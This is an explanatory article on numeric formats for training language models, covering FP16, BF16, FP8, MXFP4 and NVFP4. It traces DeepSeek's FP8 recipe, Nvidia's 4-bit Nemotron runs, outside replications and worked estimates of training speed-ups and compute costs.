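Nvidia added BF16 support in 2020 with Ampere, the generation that includes the A100. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained a 104-billion-parameter trial model in FP16 on V100s, which lack BF16, and training repeatedly became unstable. BigScience suspected FP16 was the cause and used BF16 on A100s for its final model, BLOOM, in 2022. Meta trained a model of similar size, OPT-175B, in FP16 the same year, so large FP16 runs were possible, but BF16 removed one source of failure. An A100 runs the two formats at the same speed, so this benefit of the new generation doesn't appear in peak throughput.

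The choice between the two formats is still open for some work. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) argues for going back to FP16 in reinforcement learning, where one program generates a model's answers and another trains the model on them. FP16 rounds more finely, so the two programs' calculations differ less. Loss scaling is now standard in training software, so switching can require only one configuration change.

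### FP8 and DeepSeek-V3

In 2018, IBM researchers published results for training in 8-bit floating point (FP8), using simulated arithmetic. A year later, they proposed one 8-bit layout for the forward pass and another, with more exponent bits, for gradients. Nvidia's Hopper chips, announced in March 2022, supported a similar pair, E4M3 and E5M2. In November 2023, the start-up Inflection AI said it had trained its Inflection-2 model in FP8 on 5,000 Hopper chips (H100s), but the model was closed.

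DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It trained the model using FP8 on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time.

Two weaknesses of FP8 on Hopper help to explain the delay. One is that it handles outliers poorly. Software normally scales an array of numbers so that the largest one fits the format. If one activation (a number passed between layers) is far larger than the rest, this scaling pushes ordinary values towards zero.

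The other is the accumulator. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that the H800's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products. Once a running sum reaches 1,000, a 14-bit accumulator can move only in steps of about 0.06, so it loses smaller contributions. At that size, FP32's steps are about a thousand times smaller. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2 per cent.

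DeepSeek's recipe for a matrix multiplication handles both problems:

1. The software divides each token's activations into groups of 128 and the weights into blocks of 128 × 128.
2. It finds the largest value in each group or block, chooses a scale factor that fits this value to FP8's range, and rounds everything to E4M3. An outlier now affects only its own group.
3. The tensor cores multiply the FP8 numbers and add up 128 products for each output.
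4. The ordinary cores multiply this partial sum by the scale factors and add it to a running total in FP32.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 along the whole row, the chip writes the result in BF16 or FP32.

In a layer with 8,192 inputs, step 4 happens 64 times for each output. The tensor cores can keep working during that step because the H800 can multiply one set of numbers while it moves the sums of another. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that improved precision significantly without adding much overhead.

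DeepSeek used FP8 for all three multiplications in a layer, which compute the forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients. Smaller groups reduced the need for range, so it could use E4M3 throughout and didn't need E5M2 for gradients. It kept the attention operations, the first and last layers and a few other sensitive parts in BF16 or FP32, and the master weights in FP32.

DeepSeek trained two smaller test models in both FP8 and BF16, using about a trillion tokens for each run. The FP8 versions' loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the BF16 versions', a difference DeepSeek considered within the normal randomness of training.

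*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's unusual recipe as confirmation that earlier FP8 methods had not been economically viable. If they had been stable enough, DeepSeek wouldn't have needed to write its own matrix-multiplication code. Inflection-2 is a weak counterexample because Inflection published no recipe that others could check. For open models at least, FP8 training needed new software as well as FP8 circuits, and that software ran on chips already on sale.

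DeepSeek also asked chipmakers for more precise accumulators and for tensor cores that apply scale factors themselves. Nvidia had announced Blackwell, whose tensor cores apply scale factors, nine months before DeepSeek published the request, so DeepSeek's recipe can't have been the reason for the feature. In its report, DeepSeek notes that its method resembles microscaling, which several chipmakers had already adopted.

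### The microscaling standard

Microscaling is a form of block scaling for very short formats. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, issued a microscaling specification in September 2023. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm wrote it together, so both makers and large buyers of AI chips contributed. IBM researchers had published work on simulated 4-bit training in 2020, but with different number formats.

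The specification's 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores each value in FP4 and gives every 32 values a shared 8-bit scale. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scale has only exponent bits, so it must be a power of two. This can waste part of FP4's small range. Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.03. Dividing it by a scale of 1/128 gives 3.84, which rounds to 4 and leaves FP4's maximum value of 6 unused. Dividing it by the next smaller scale, 1/256, gives 7.68, which exceeds that maximum.

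Nvidia's NVFP4 can use a scale close to 0.005, which maps 0.03 to almost exactly 6. It also halves the block size to 16. It uses slightly more storage, 4.5 bits per value compared with 4.25, and its scales cover a narrower range, so it needs another scale for the whole array. Blackwell supports both formats.

### Pretrained in 4 bits or only served in 4 bits

Many developers now advertise 4-bit models, but they used longer formats for most of these during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses most of the data. They round the weights to 4 bits later so the model needs less memory when people use it. For some prominent open models, the table separates the format used in pretraining from the one used to run the model.

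| Model | Developer | 4-bit multiplication in pretraining | 4-bit weights when served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | most layers | yes, in the NVFP4 version |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | most layers | yes, in the NVFP4 version |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | forward pass of the expert layers | yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | no | expert layers |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | not disclosed | expert layers |
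| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | no | expert layers, in INT4 |

All six are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. The experts hold most of the weights, so storing the experts in 4 bits saves most of the memory.

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the smallest of its Nemotron 3 family, in BF16. It then pretrained Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. According to its report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the last 15 per cent of the network, the attention projections and several other parts stayed in BF16. One type of layer used an 8-bit format because too many of its values rounded to zero in NVFP4. The old problem with gradients also came back, and by the end of training 7 per cent of the model's parameters had a gradient of exactly zero. Nvidia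 thinks NVFP4 was partly the cause.

Nvidia pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. This is the largest demonstration of stable and accurate training in NVFP4 that Nvidia knows of. At three points in the run, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in BF16 for comparison. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the NVFP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4 per cent higher than that of the BF16 copies.

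The run also broke down twice. Nvidia traced the first breakdown, at 8 trillion tokens, to accumulating some gradients in BF16, and fixed it by going back to FP32. It never found the cause of the second, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching from NVFP4 to BF16 didn't help, so Nvidia restarted from an earlier point, began lowering the learning rate sooner and cut the planned length of training. The failed switch is some evidence that NVFP4 wasn't the cause, but it doesn't rule out damage from 4-bit arithmetic earlier in the run. Activations in the early layers had started growing abnormally at about 7.5 trillion tokens.

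Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used 4 bits more sparingly. *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, which it published in November 2026, reports that it trained Inkling 2 Small with NVFP4 in the forward pass of the expert layers and MXFP8, an 8-bit format, in the backward pass. Unlike Nvidia, it used the same arrangement from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. Pretraining was 8 per cent faster than with MXFP8 throughout, and the largest reinforcement learning jobs were 20 per cent faster.

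Those gains are small for a chip that multiplies three times as fast in NVFP4 as in MXFP8. The forward pass accounts for about a third of the matrix arithmetic in training. Even in a run made up entirely of expert layers, tripling the speed of the forward pass would speed up the whole run by only 29 per cent. Attention, communication between chips and other work reduce the gain further.

DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest example of a model that adopted 4-bit weights only after pretraining. DeepSeek used quantization-aware training, in which the model trains with rounded weights so it learns to work despite the rounding. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the software rounds each expert weight to MXFP4 and then converts it to FP8 for the multiplication. FP8's extra exponent bits can represent the differences between the 4-bit blocks' scales, so the conversion loses nothing, and DeepSeek could reuse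 its FP8 training software unchanged. OpenAI and Moonshot AI also introduced 4-bit weights after pretraining, in gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking.

The format in a published model's name describes the released weights and can differ from the format used in training. Nvidia pretrained Ultra in NVFP4 but publishes the base model in BF16. It makes the NVFP4 version for serving in a separate step, which shrinks the model from 1,121 gigabytes to 352. That version also runs on Hopper, which has no FP4 circuits and so multiplies the 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) labels Nvidia's newer models the same way, with BF16 base models and separate NVFP4 versions.

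Nvidia's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports that 512 Blackwell Ultra chips finished the MLPerf benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B in 64.6 minutes using NVFP4, 1.9 times as fast as an earlier FP8 entry. A run that short demonstrates speed but doesn't produce a finished model. The FP8 entry also used the original Blackwell chips, so the change in format doesn't explain the whole difference.

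### How long adoption takes

| Format | Early research result | Chips with matrix circuits for it | Early large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2015 to 2017 | Volta, 2017 | RoBERTa, 2019 |
| BF16 | 2015 in Google's software, 2019 in a broad study | TPU v2, 2017; Ampere, 2020 | BERT, 2018; BLOOM, 2022 |
| FP8 | 2018 | Hopper, 2023 in volume | Inflection-2, 2023; DeepSeek-V3, 2024 |
| 4-bit formats | 2020, simulated | Blackwell, late 2024 in volume | Nemotron 3 Super, 2026 |

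No model in the table came before a chip that could multiply in the model's format. This supports the delivery claim, but it isn't surprising, because simulating a format on an older chip adds work. A developer who did this for a full training run would pay more for a less accurate model.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) measured how quickly new training formats spread after the first developers adopt them. Epoch AI used a language model to search the technical reports and code of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025, and could identify the training format for 272 of them. FP16 and BF16 each gained some early users within two years, reached about half of models by around year three and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI projected that FP8 could be standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training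 might follow.

The classifications seem fairly reliable. Epoch AI checked them against 194 hand-assigned labels and found eight errors. A larger dataset with 570 identified models showed very similar trends.

The study's main weakness is that it could not identify the number format of the other 565 models, about two-thirds of the total. Developers of many recent high-profile models disclose little about training, so the identified models are not a random sample. Epoch AI also found that early adopters tend to be among the models with the most training compute in their year. If closed developers adopt new formats early without disclosing it, the study dates adoption too late.

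The projection is also based on only two earlier formats. BF16 was an easy change for most developers because it ran as fast as FP16 on the same chips and removed the need for loss scaling. FP8 offers a larger saving but is harder to use, as DeepSeek's recipe shows, so its adoption could be faster or slower than BF16's.

Evidence from 2026 fits a move to 8 bits or fewer by 2028, but it fits less well with FP8 as the single standard. DeepSeek still uses its FP8 framework. Nvidia went from BF16 in Nemotron 3 Nano to mostly NVFP4 in Super and Ultra, without an FP8 model in between. Inkling 2 Small combines 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. These are a few open models from developers with a strong interest in low precision, so they can't show what share of all models has switched. They suggest that assigning one format to each model, as Epoch AI's method requires, will become harder.

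### Features that shipped but saw little use in training

Since Ampere, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip two zeros in every four weights, a feature called 2:4 structured sparsity. Hopper and Blackwell both support it, but the published recipes for DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron 3 Ultra don't use it.

Sparsity is poorly suited to training because the weights keep changing, so the software must repeatedly select which ones to set to zero. The backward pass also reads the weight matrix in the other direction, and in that direction there may not be two zeros in every group of four. Calculating the gradients for the weights means multiplying activations by other gradients, so zeros among the weights don't speed up that step. Even if sparsity doubled the speed of the other two multiplications in a layer with no overhead, training would be at most 1.5 times as fast. The procedure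 that Nvidia researchers published in 2021 trains the model normally, removes half the weights and then trains it again, so inference takes less computation but training takes more.

Nvidia similarly dropped support for 4-bit integers (INT4) from Hopper's tensor cores, although INT4 had been four times as fast as the 16-bit formats on the A100. INT4's 16 evenly spaced values suit gradients poorly because gradients vary enormously in size. Developers still store weights in INT4 for inference, as Moonshot AI does in Kimi K2 Thinking, but this saves memory even on chips that can't multiply in INT4.

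Both features raised a chip generation's advertised speed but did not make large models train faster. Anyone who judged progress from chip specifications in 2020 would have counted gains that developers mostly never received.

### Whether research shapes chips or chips shape research

In the delivery account, research influences chips. Microscaling fits this account best, because the specification came out before chips supported it. FP8 also fits, since IBM published its first FP8 results more than three years before Nvidia announced Hopper. With FP16, research and chips developed together. Nvidia released the V100 a few months before Narang and colleagues, several of whom worked at Nvidia, published their method.

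Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that hardware also shapes research. In her account, a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out the key methods by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical only when people adapted GPUs, which were originally built for video games. She also worries that as chips become more specialised for today's networks, it will become more expensive to try anything else.

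The history of number formats supports part of this argument. Researchers could study FP8 on chips that didn't support it by simulating the format. Simulation is slow, so it suits small experiments better than full-scale training. In 2026, Wang and colleagues at AMD were still simulating MXFP4 on MI300X chips, and they trained a 20-billion-parameter model on a benchmark task with no gain in speed. The large 4-bit runs at Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab used Blackwell chips. Hardware therefore affects which methods researchers can test at scale more than it affects which ones they can think of.

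But formats can also fail after getting hardware support. Ampere had circuits for INT4 and 1-bit numbers, but neither became a standard way to train large models. Narang and colleagues noted that earlier attempts to use 1-bit and other very short formats had lost accuracy on larger image models.

Chipmakers can also make the opposite error of never building a circuit for a good method, which is much harder to detect. DeepSeek-V4 may become a test case. It multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations. DeepSeek says that current chips have the same peak speed for this as for multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and estimates that future hardware could do it a third more efficiently. If no chipmaker builds a circuit for this, the method will save memory but won't speed up the arithmetic, and developers may drop it for a format that Nvidia supports.

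## Training experiments in 4-bit precision

Nvidia's Nemotron runs show that a developer can pretrain a large model mostly in 4 bits, but they give little evidence of how much better the model would have been in a longer format. To measure that, researchers train the same model twice on the same data, once in 4 bits and once in a longer format, and compare the losses. Blackwell multiplies four times as fast in FP4 as in BF16, but the overall speedup in training is smaller because multiplication is only part of each training step and a developer may need more training in 4 bits to reach the same loss.

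### One block of numbers in MXFP4 and NVFP4

Both formats store each number in E2M1, the FP4 layout, which can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. They differ in how they scale numbers to fit this range. In the table, a tensor is a whole array of numbers, such as one layer's weights.

| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
| Block scale | a power of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷ | an FP8 number (E4M3), up to 448 |
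| Scale for the whole tensor | none | one FP32 number |

The example below uses a block that contains 3.2, −1.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and follows the steps in Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). A real block would have 12 or 28 more numbers, but they don't affect the result as long as none is larger than 3.2 in absolute value.

Dividing the block by 3.2 / 6 = 0.533 would turn its largest number into 6, the largest FP4 value. But MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, and the nearest are 0.5 and 1. Dividing by 0.5 would turn 3.2 into 6.4, which is too large, so the software rounds the scale up to 1. The four numbers then round to 3, −1.5, 0.5 and 0, leaving FP4's two largest values, 4 and 6, unused.

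NVFP4 sets its scale in two steps. Suppose the largest number in the whole tensor is 12. The tensor scale is 12 / (6 × 448), or 1/224, so the block containing the 12 gets the largest E4M3 scale, 448. The example block needs a scale of 0.533, which is 119.5 times the tensor scale. E4M3 values near 119.5 are 8 apart, so the software stores the nearest one, 120, and the combined scale is 120/224 = 0.536. Dividing the block's numbers by 0.536 gives 5.97, −2.43, 1.31 and 0.37, which round to 6, −2, 1.5 and 0.5.

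| Original | Stored in MXFP4 | Value after rescaling | Stored in NVFP4 | Value after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.21 |
| −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

NVFP4 is closer for three of the four numbers and slightly worse for −1.3. Its total squared error is less than half of MXFP4's. This block favors NVFP4 because a largest value just above 3 is nearly the worst case for a power-of-two scale. If the largest value were 6, MXFP4 would use its full range.

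Without the tensor scale, many gradients would be lost, because their block scales would fall below E4M3's smallest nonzero value, about 0.002, and round to zero. But to set the tensor scale, the chip has to read the whole tensor an extra time to find its largest value.

### The safeguards in Nvidia's recipe

Nvidia first tried the simplest method, rounding the inputs of every linear layer (those that consist of a matrix multiplication) to the nearest NVFP4 value. Models trained this way diverged early, meaning the loss shot up and did not recover. The 2025 recipe adds four safeguards.

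Nvidia traced the divergence mainly to the last layers, where rounding caused the largest errors in the weight gradients. A test model with 1.2 billion parameters trained stably when Nvidia kept the last four layers in BF16, but not when it kept the first four. In its 62-layer main test model, Nvidia kept the first two and the last eight layers in BF16, about 16 per cent of the linear layers. A later check suggested that the last four would have been enough. Nvidia also kept the attention calculations, the output layer and the master weights in higher-precision formats.

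The random Hadamard transform reduces the effect of outliers. If the largest number in a block is 60, the scale is 10, and every number below 2.5 rounds to zero. The transform multiplies each group of 16 numbers by a 16 × 16 matrix whose entries are all +¼ or −¼. Each new number mixes all the old ones, so the outlier contributes 15 or −15 to each and no longer dominates the block. The software applies a matching transform to the other matrix in the multiplication, and the two cancel, leaving the product unchanged apart from rounding. Random signs in the matrix make it unlikely that a regular pattern in the data will match the matrix and stay concentrated in a few numbers. Nvidia uses the transform only when computing weight gradients. In the other two multiplications, it made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, and Nvidia thinks this is because the transform adds its own rounding errors.

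Nvidia's two-dimensional scaling gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. Without it, blocks run along the rows of the weight matrix in the forward pass and down the columns in the backward pass, and the same weight can belong to two blocks with different scales. In the example above, 0.7 became 0.80. If the largest number in its column block were 6, the scale would be 1 and 0.7 would become 0.5. The backward pass would then compute gradients for a slightly different network from the one that made the predictions. A scale shared by 256 weights fits them less closely, but the training loss was lower.

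Stochastic rounding keeps small gradients from always being rounded to zero. If a gradient is 0.1 after scaling at each of 1,000 steps, rounding to the nearest value gives 0 every time, so the total is 0 instead of 100. Stochastic rounding gives 0.5 with a probability of 20 per cent and 0 otherwise, so the total is close to 100. Its individual errors are larger on average, so Nvidia uses it only for gradients. Applying it to weights or activations made the 1.2-billion-parameter model diverge.

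### A 10-trillion-token test

Nvidia tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The model replaces most attention layers with Mamba layers, which relate tokens to one another with less computation. For the first 80 per cent of training, the NVFP4 loss was less than 1 per cent higher than the FP8 loss. Nvidia then began lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and the gap widened to slightly above 1.5 per cent.

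The two models' benchmark scores were close:

| Benchmark | Subject | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU | knowledge | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ | coding | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ | coding | 59.11 | 55.91 |

The NVFP4 model scored lower than the FP8 baseline on both coding tests. Nvidia suspects noise, because the MBPP+ score fell at the last checkpoint. That is plausible, since the NVFP4 model scored higher on GSM8K by about as much. But Nvidia trained only one model in each format, so its results don't rule out a small real loss in coding ability. The FP8 baseline also had rounding errors, so the gap to a BF16 model might have been larger.

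Nvidia also tested whether the model needed every safeguard by resuming training from a checkpoint at 3.43 trillion tokens with one safeguard removed at a time. The loss got worse in each case. Some details mattered only in the larger model. The size of the Hadamard matrix made almost no difference at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 12 billion a 4 × 4 matrix gave a higher loss than a 16 × 16 one. Randomising the matrix's signs also helped only the larger model.

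When Nvidia switched from NVFP4 to BF16 for the last 18 per cent of training, the loss matched the FP8 baseline. Switching only the forward pass reduced the gap in loss from 1.5 to 0.5 per cent and required BF16 for only about 6 per cent of the run's total computation.

### Comparing recipes over a trillion tokens

Other researchers have since proposed improvements to Nvidia's recipe, mostly tested on small models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compared several of these improvements in longer runs and combined the best into a recipe called Mosaic NVFP4. The study is a collaboration between Nvidia, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and the software company Red Hat's AI group, and seven of its ten authors work at Nvidia.

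One of those techniques, Four Over Six, reduces the error caused by the wide gap between FP4's two largest values, 4 and 6. A scaled number near 5 has a large error whichever of them it is rounded to. For each block, the software tries two scales, one that maps the largest number to 6 and one that maps it to 4, and keeps the one with the smaller total error. In the example block, mapping 3.2 to 4 gives a total squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.068 for mapping it to 6, so the software would map it to 4.

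The other technique, MS-EDEN, replaces stochastic rounding. It comes from Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, a study by researchers at ISTA and Red Hat AI. Stochastic rounding is right on average but noisy, because it makes a separate random choice for every number and FP4 values are far apart. On normally distributed test data, its mean squared error was 2.6 times that of rounding to the nearest value. MS-EDEN works in four steps:

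1. The software applies a random Hadamard transform to the numbers.
2. It rounds each one to the nearest FP4 value.
3. It measures how much the rounding has shrunk or stretched each block of 16 and calculates a correction to the block's scale, usually of no more than 6 per cent.
4. FP8 is too coarse to store such a small correction exactly, so the software rounds the corrected scale up or down at random, with probabilities that make it right on average.

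This method requires one random choice per block, on a finer grid, instead of 16 on a coarse grid. Its error is only about 4 per cent higher than with ordinary rounding.

Mosaic NVFP4 uses MS-EDEN for gradients and Four Over Six for weights and activations. It drops two-dimensional scaling, so each row block of weights gets its own scale and the software rounds the weights again for the backward pass. The last 15 per cent of the layers stay in BF16.

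Agrusa and colleagues trained two models on a trillion tokens each and compared them with BF16 versions. With Mosaic NVFP4, the final training loss of an ordinary (dense) model with 8 billion parameters was less than 1.2 per cent higher than in BF16. For a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, the gap was less than 0.81 per cent. With Nvidia's 2025 recipe, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. The differences between the two recipes are small but probably real, because repeated runs of the same recipe differed by less than 0.07 per cent.

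The improvement hardly showed up in benchmarks. Agrusa and colleagues compared the two recipes on six tests or groups of tests for each model. Only two of the twelve differences were larger than the variation between repeated runs, and both favoured Mosaic NVFP4. They published no benchmark scores for the BF16 models, so the study doesn't show how large a drop in ability, if any, comes with the remaining loss gap.

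With every linear layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have missed the failure. The ranking of the recipes also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Short runs can therefore expose a recipe that fails quickly, but they are a poor guide to which recipe will be most accurate in a long run.

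Some architectures may not need the BF16 layers. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers. The model rescales its internal values to a fixed overall size in every layer, which may prevent the extreme values that cause problems in other architectures. It is hard to tell how much the 4-bit arithmetic reduced the model's quality, because the paper gives no BF16 run for comparison and Nvidia then trained the model on another 1.5 trillion tokens in BF16.

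### Replications outside Nvidia

Nvidia designed NVFP4 and sells the chips that run it, so it benefits if 4-bit training looks accurate. It has published unfavourable results, including the late divergence, and released its recipe in its public Transformer Engine software. But its largest experiments would be expensive for others to repeat, and outside tests have been smaller.

*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule as one of Nvidia's own test models, but on different data and for only 189 billion tokens. In the last 250 steps, the average training loss with Nvidia's recipe was 3.6 per cent higher than in BF16. On held-out text, the gap was 2.1 per cent. The held-out figure is probably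 fairer, because they had restarted the NVFP4 run and its data order halfway through, so the two training losses may come from different text.

| Test of Nvidia's 2025 recipe | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss increase over BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | about 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 billion | 189 billion | 2.1% |
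| Panferov and colleagues | 1.9 billion | 38 billion | 1.9% |
| Panferov and colleagues | 560 million | 11 billion | 1.6% |

The outside results are slightly worse than Nvidia's but similar in size. Panferov and colleagues put every linear layer in 4 bits, without Nvidia's BF16 exemptions, which would tend to widen their gap. They are also not fully independent of Nvidia, whose staff advised on the methods and reviewed the manuscript. Three of the four authors later worked with Nvidia on the Mosaic study.

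Two other studies found that additional techniques can narrow the gap. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a technique called HCP reduced it from 0.94 to 0.59 per cent for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens. The full method took about 9 per cent more training time than a plain NVFP4 run. In *Towards Efficient Pre-training*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with FP4 in the forward pass of its feed-forward layers and FP8 in most other parts. Its loss was 1.6 per cent higher than an FP16 model's, and a short final stage in FP16 reduced the gap to 0.1 per cent.

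Outside researchers have confirmed that 4-bit training works at small and medium scale, and that it leaves a loss gap of one or two per cent unless the developer corrects for it. They haven't tested the recipe over trillions of tokens. Agrusa and colleagues found that the rankings of recipes were still changing at 150 billion tokens, and most of the outside runs were shorter than that, so they can't establish which recipe is best.

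Two of these studies also bear on the delivery claim. Zhou and colleagues calculated that their FP4 method would reduce the cost of training by about 30 per cent, but they couldn't measure any saving because they simulated FP4 on hardware that didn't support it. Hu and colleagues also had to emulate a format in software, because no Blackwell chip supports UE5M3. NVFP4's block scales are never negative, so their sign bit is unused, and UE5M3 uses it as a fifth exponent bit. With Nvidia's other settings unchanged, this nearly halved the held-out loss gap, from 2.1 to 1.1 per cent. Hu and colleagues want future chips to support the format.

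### How much faster a whole training step runs

Suppose that matrix multiplication takes 70 per cent of the time in a BF16 training step, and that 85 per cent of the multiplication can run in FP4 at four times the speed. These shares are illustrative, although 85 per cent is consistent with Nvidia's advice to keep about 15 per cent of the linear layers in a higher-precision format.

The part of the step that speeds up takes 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595 of the original time. A fourfold speedup cuts this to 0.595 / 4 = 0.149, while the other 0.405 stays the same. The new step takes 0.149 + 0.405 = 0.554 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast.

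| Speed of the low-precision multiplications, compared with BF16 | Speed of the whole step |
|---|---|
| 2 times (FP8) | 1.4 times |
| 4 times (FP4 on Blackwell) | 1.8 times |
| 6 times (FP4 on Blackwell Ultra) | 2.0 times |
| infinitely fast | 2.5 times |

For a developer who already trains in FP8, moving to FP4 on a Blackwell chip would make a training step only 1.27 times as fast. Each further increase in FP4 speed helps less, because the rest of the step takes up a growing share of the time. On Blackwell Ultra, BF16 multiplication and other work would take up about 80 per cent of the step's time.

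The calculation is still somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the time the chip spends finding scales, applying transforms and rounding. Panferov and colleagues included this time when they measured the speed of linear layers on a B200, a Blackwell chip. Even in layers the size of those in a 22-billion-parameter model, 4-bit precision was at most 2.5 times as fast as BF16. In small models, the overhead cancelled the gain. Replacing 4 with 2.5 in the example lowers the speed-up for the whole step from 1.8 to about 1.6.

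Developers have measured speed-ups close to that. On a server with eight B200s, Panferov and colleagues ran complete training steps 1.48 times as fast as in BF16 for a 3.3-billion-parameter model and 1.68 times as fast for an 11-billion-parameter one. They called these speed-ups disappointing next to the theoretical fourfold gain. Nvidia's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports gains of up to about 1.6 times for its low-precision recipes, which include NVFP4. The small Dory model trained only about 1.2 times as fast as in BF16.

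The safeguards account for part of the shortfall. Hu and colleagues removed the Hadamard transform from Nvidia's recipe and put the last layers in FP4 too. On one chip, this made the forward and backward passes 21 per cent faster. But when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model this way, its loss spiked repeatedly and finished about 8 per cent above the BF16 model's. Panferov and colleagues' speed-ups are for a recipe with every linear layer in 4 bits, so a developer who needs BF16 layers for stability would probably get a somewhat smaller speed-up.

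### What a small loss gap costs in compute

Closing a 1 per cent gap in loss can take a lot of extra compute, because loss falls very slowly as training continues. A scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with more training, gives a rough estimate of how much. The simplest version for a model of fixed size is L = k / Dᵇ, where L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and k and b are constants.

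An experiment in Nvidia's 2025 paper can be used to estimate b. Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in BF16, NVFP4 and MXFP4. The final NVFP4 loss was about 1.5 per cent above the BF16 loss, and the final MXFP4 loss was about 2.5 per cent above it. The MXFP4 model needed 1.36 trillion tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. Training on 1.36 times as many tokens therefore lowered the loss by a factor of 1.025 / 1.015, or about 1 per cent, which makes b about 0.032.

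Closing a gap of g then takes (1 + g)^(1/b) times as many tokens, and compute rises in proportion. For a gap of 1.2 per cent, the factor is 1.012^31, or about 1.45. If each step runs 1.6 times as fast as in BF16, the developer reaches the same loss only 1.6 / 1.45 = 1.1 times as fast.

| 4-bit run | Loss gap to BF16 | Extra tokens to close it | Net speed-up over BF16, if steps run 1.6 times as fast |
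|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 2025 recipe, 8B model | 1.5% | 60% | none |
| Mosaic NVFP4, 8B model | 1.2% | 45% | 1.1 times |
| Mosaic NVFP4, 30B mixture-of-experts model | 0.81% | 29% | 1.2 times |

On these figures, the loss gap cancels most or all of the gain in speed, so even small improvements in a recipe are worth having. Mosaic NVFP4 reduces the gap from about 1.4 to 1.2 per cent, which means the 8-billion-parameter model needs about 7 per cent fewer tokens to match BF16.

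The estimates are rough, because they rest on one experiment with rounded results. If the difference between the two 4-bit formats were 0.8 percentage points instead of 1, closing a gap of 1.2 per cent would take about 60 per cent more tokens instead of 45. The formula also holds model size fixed, and making the model larger as well as adding tokens might close the gap with less compute. On the other hand, most scaling laws include a minimum loss that no amount of training can get below, and as a model approaches it, each further 1 per cent reduction takes more training.

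The gap in loss may also be smaller in production runs. Nemotron 3 Ultra's loss was less than 0.4 per cent higher than that of its BF16 copies, and by the same formula, closing that gap would take at most 13 per cent more tokens. But the copies started from weights that Nvidia had already trained in NVFP4, so a model trained in BF16 from the beginning might have had a larger lead over Ultra.

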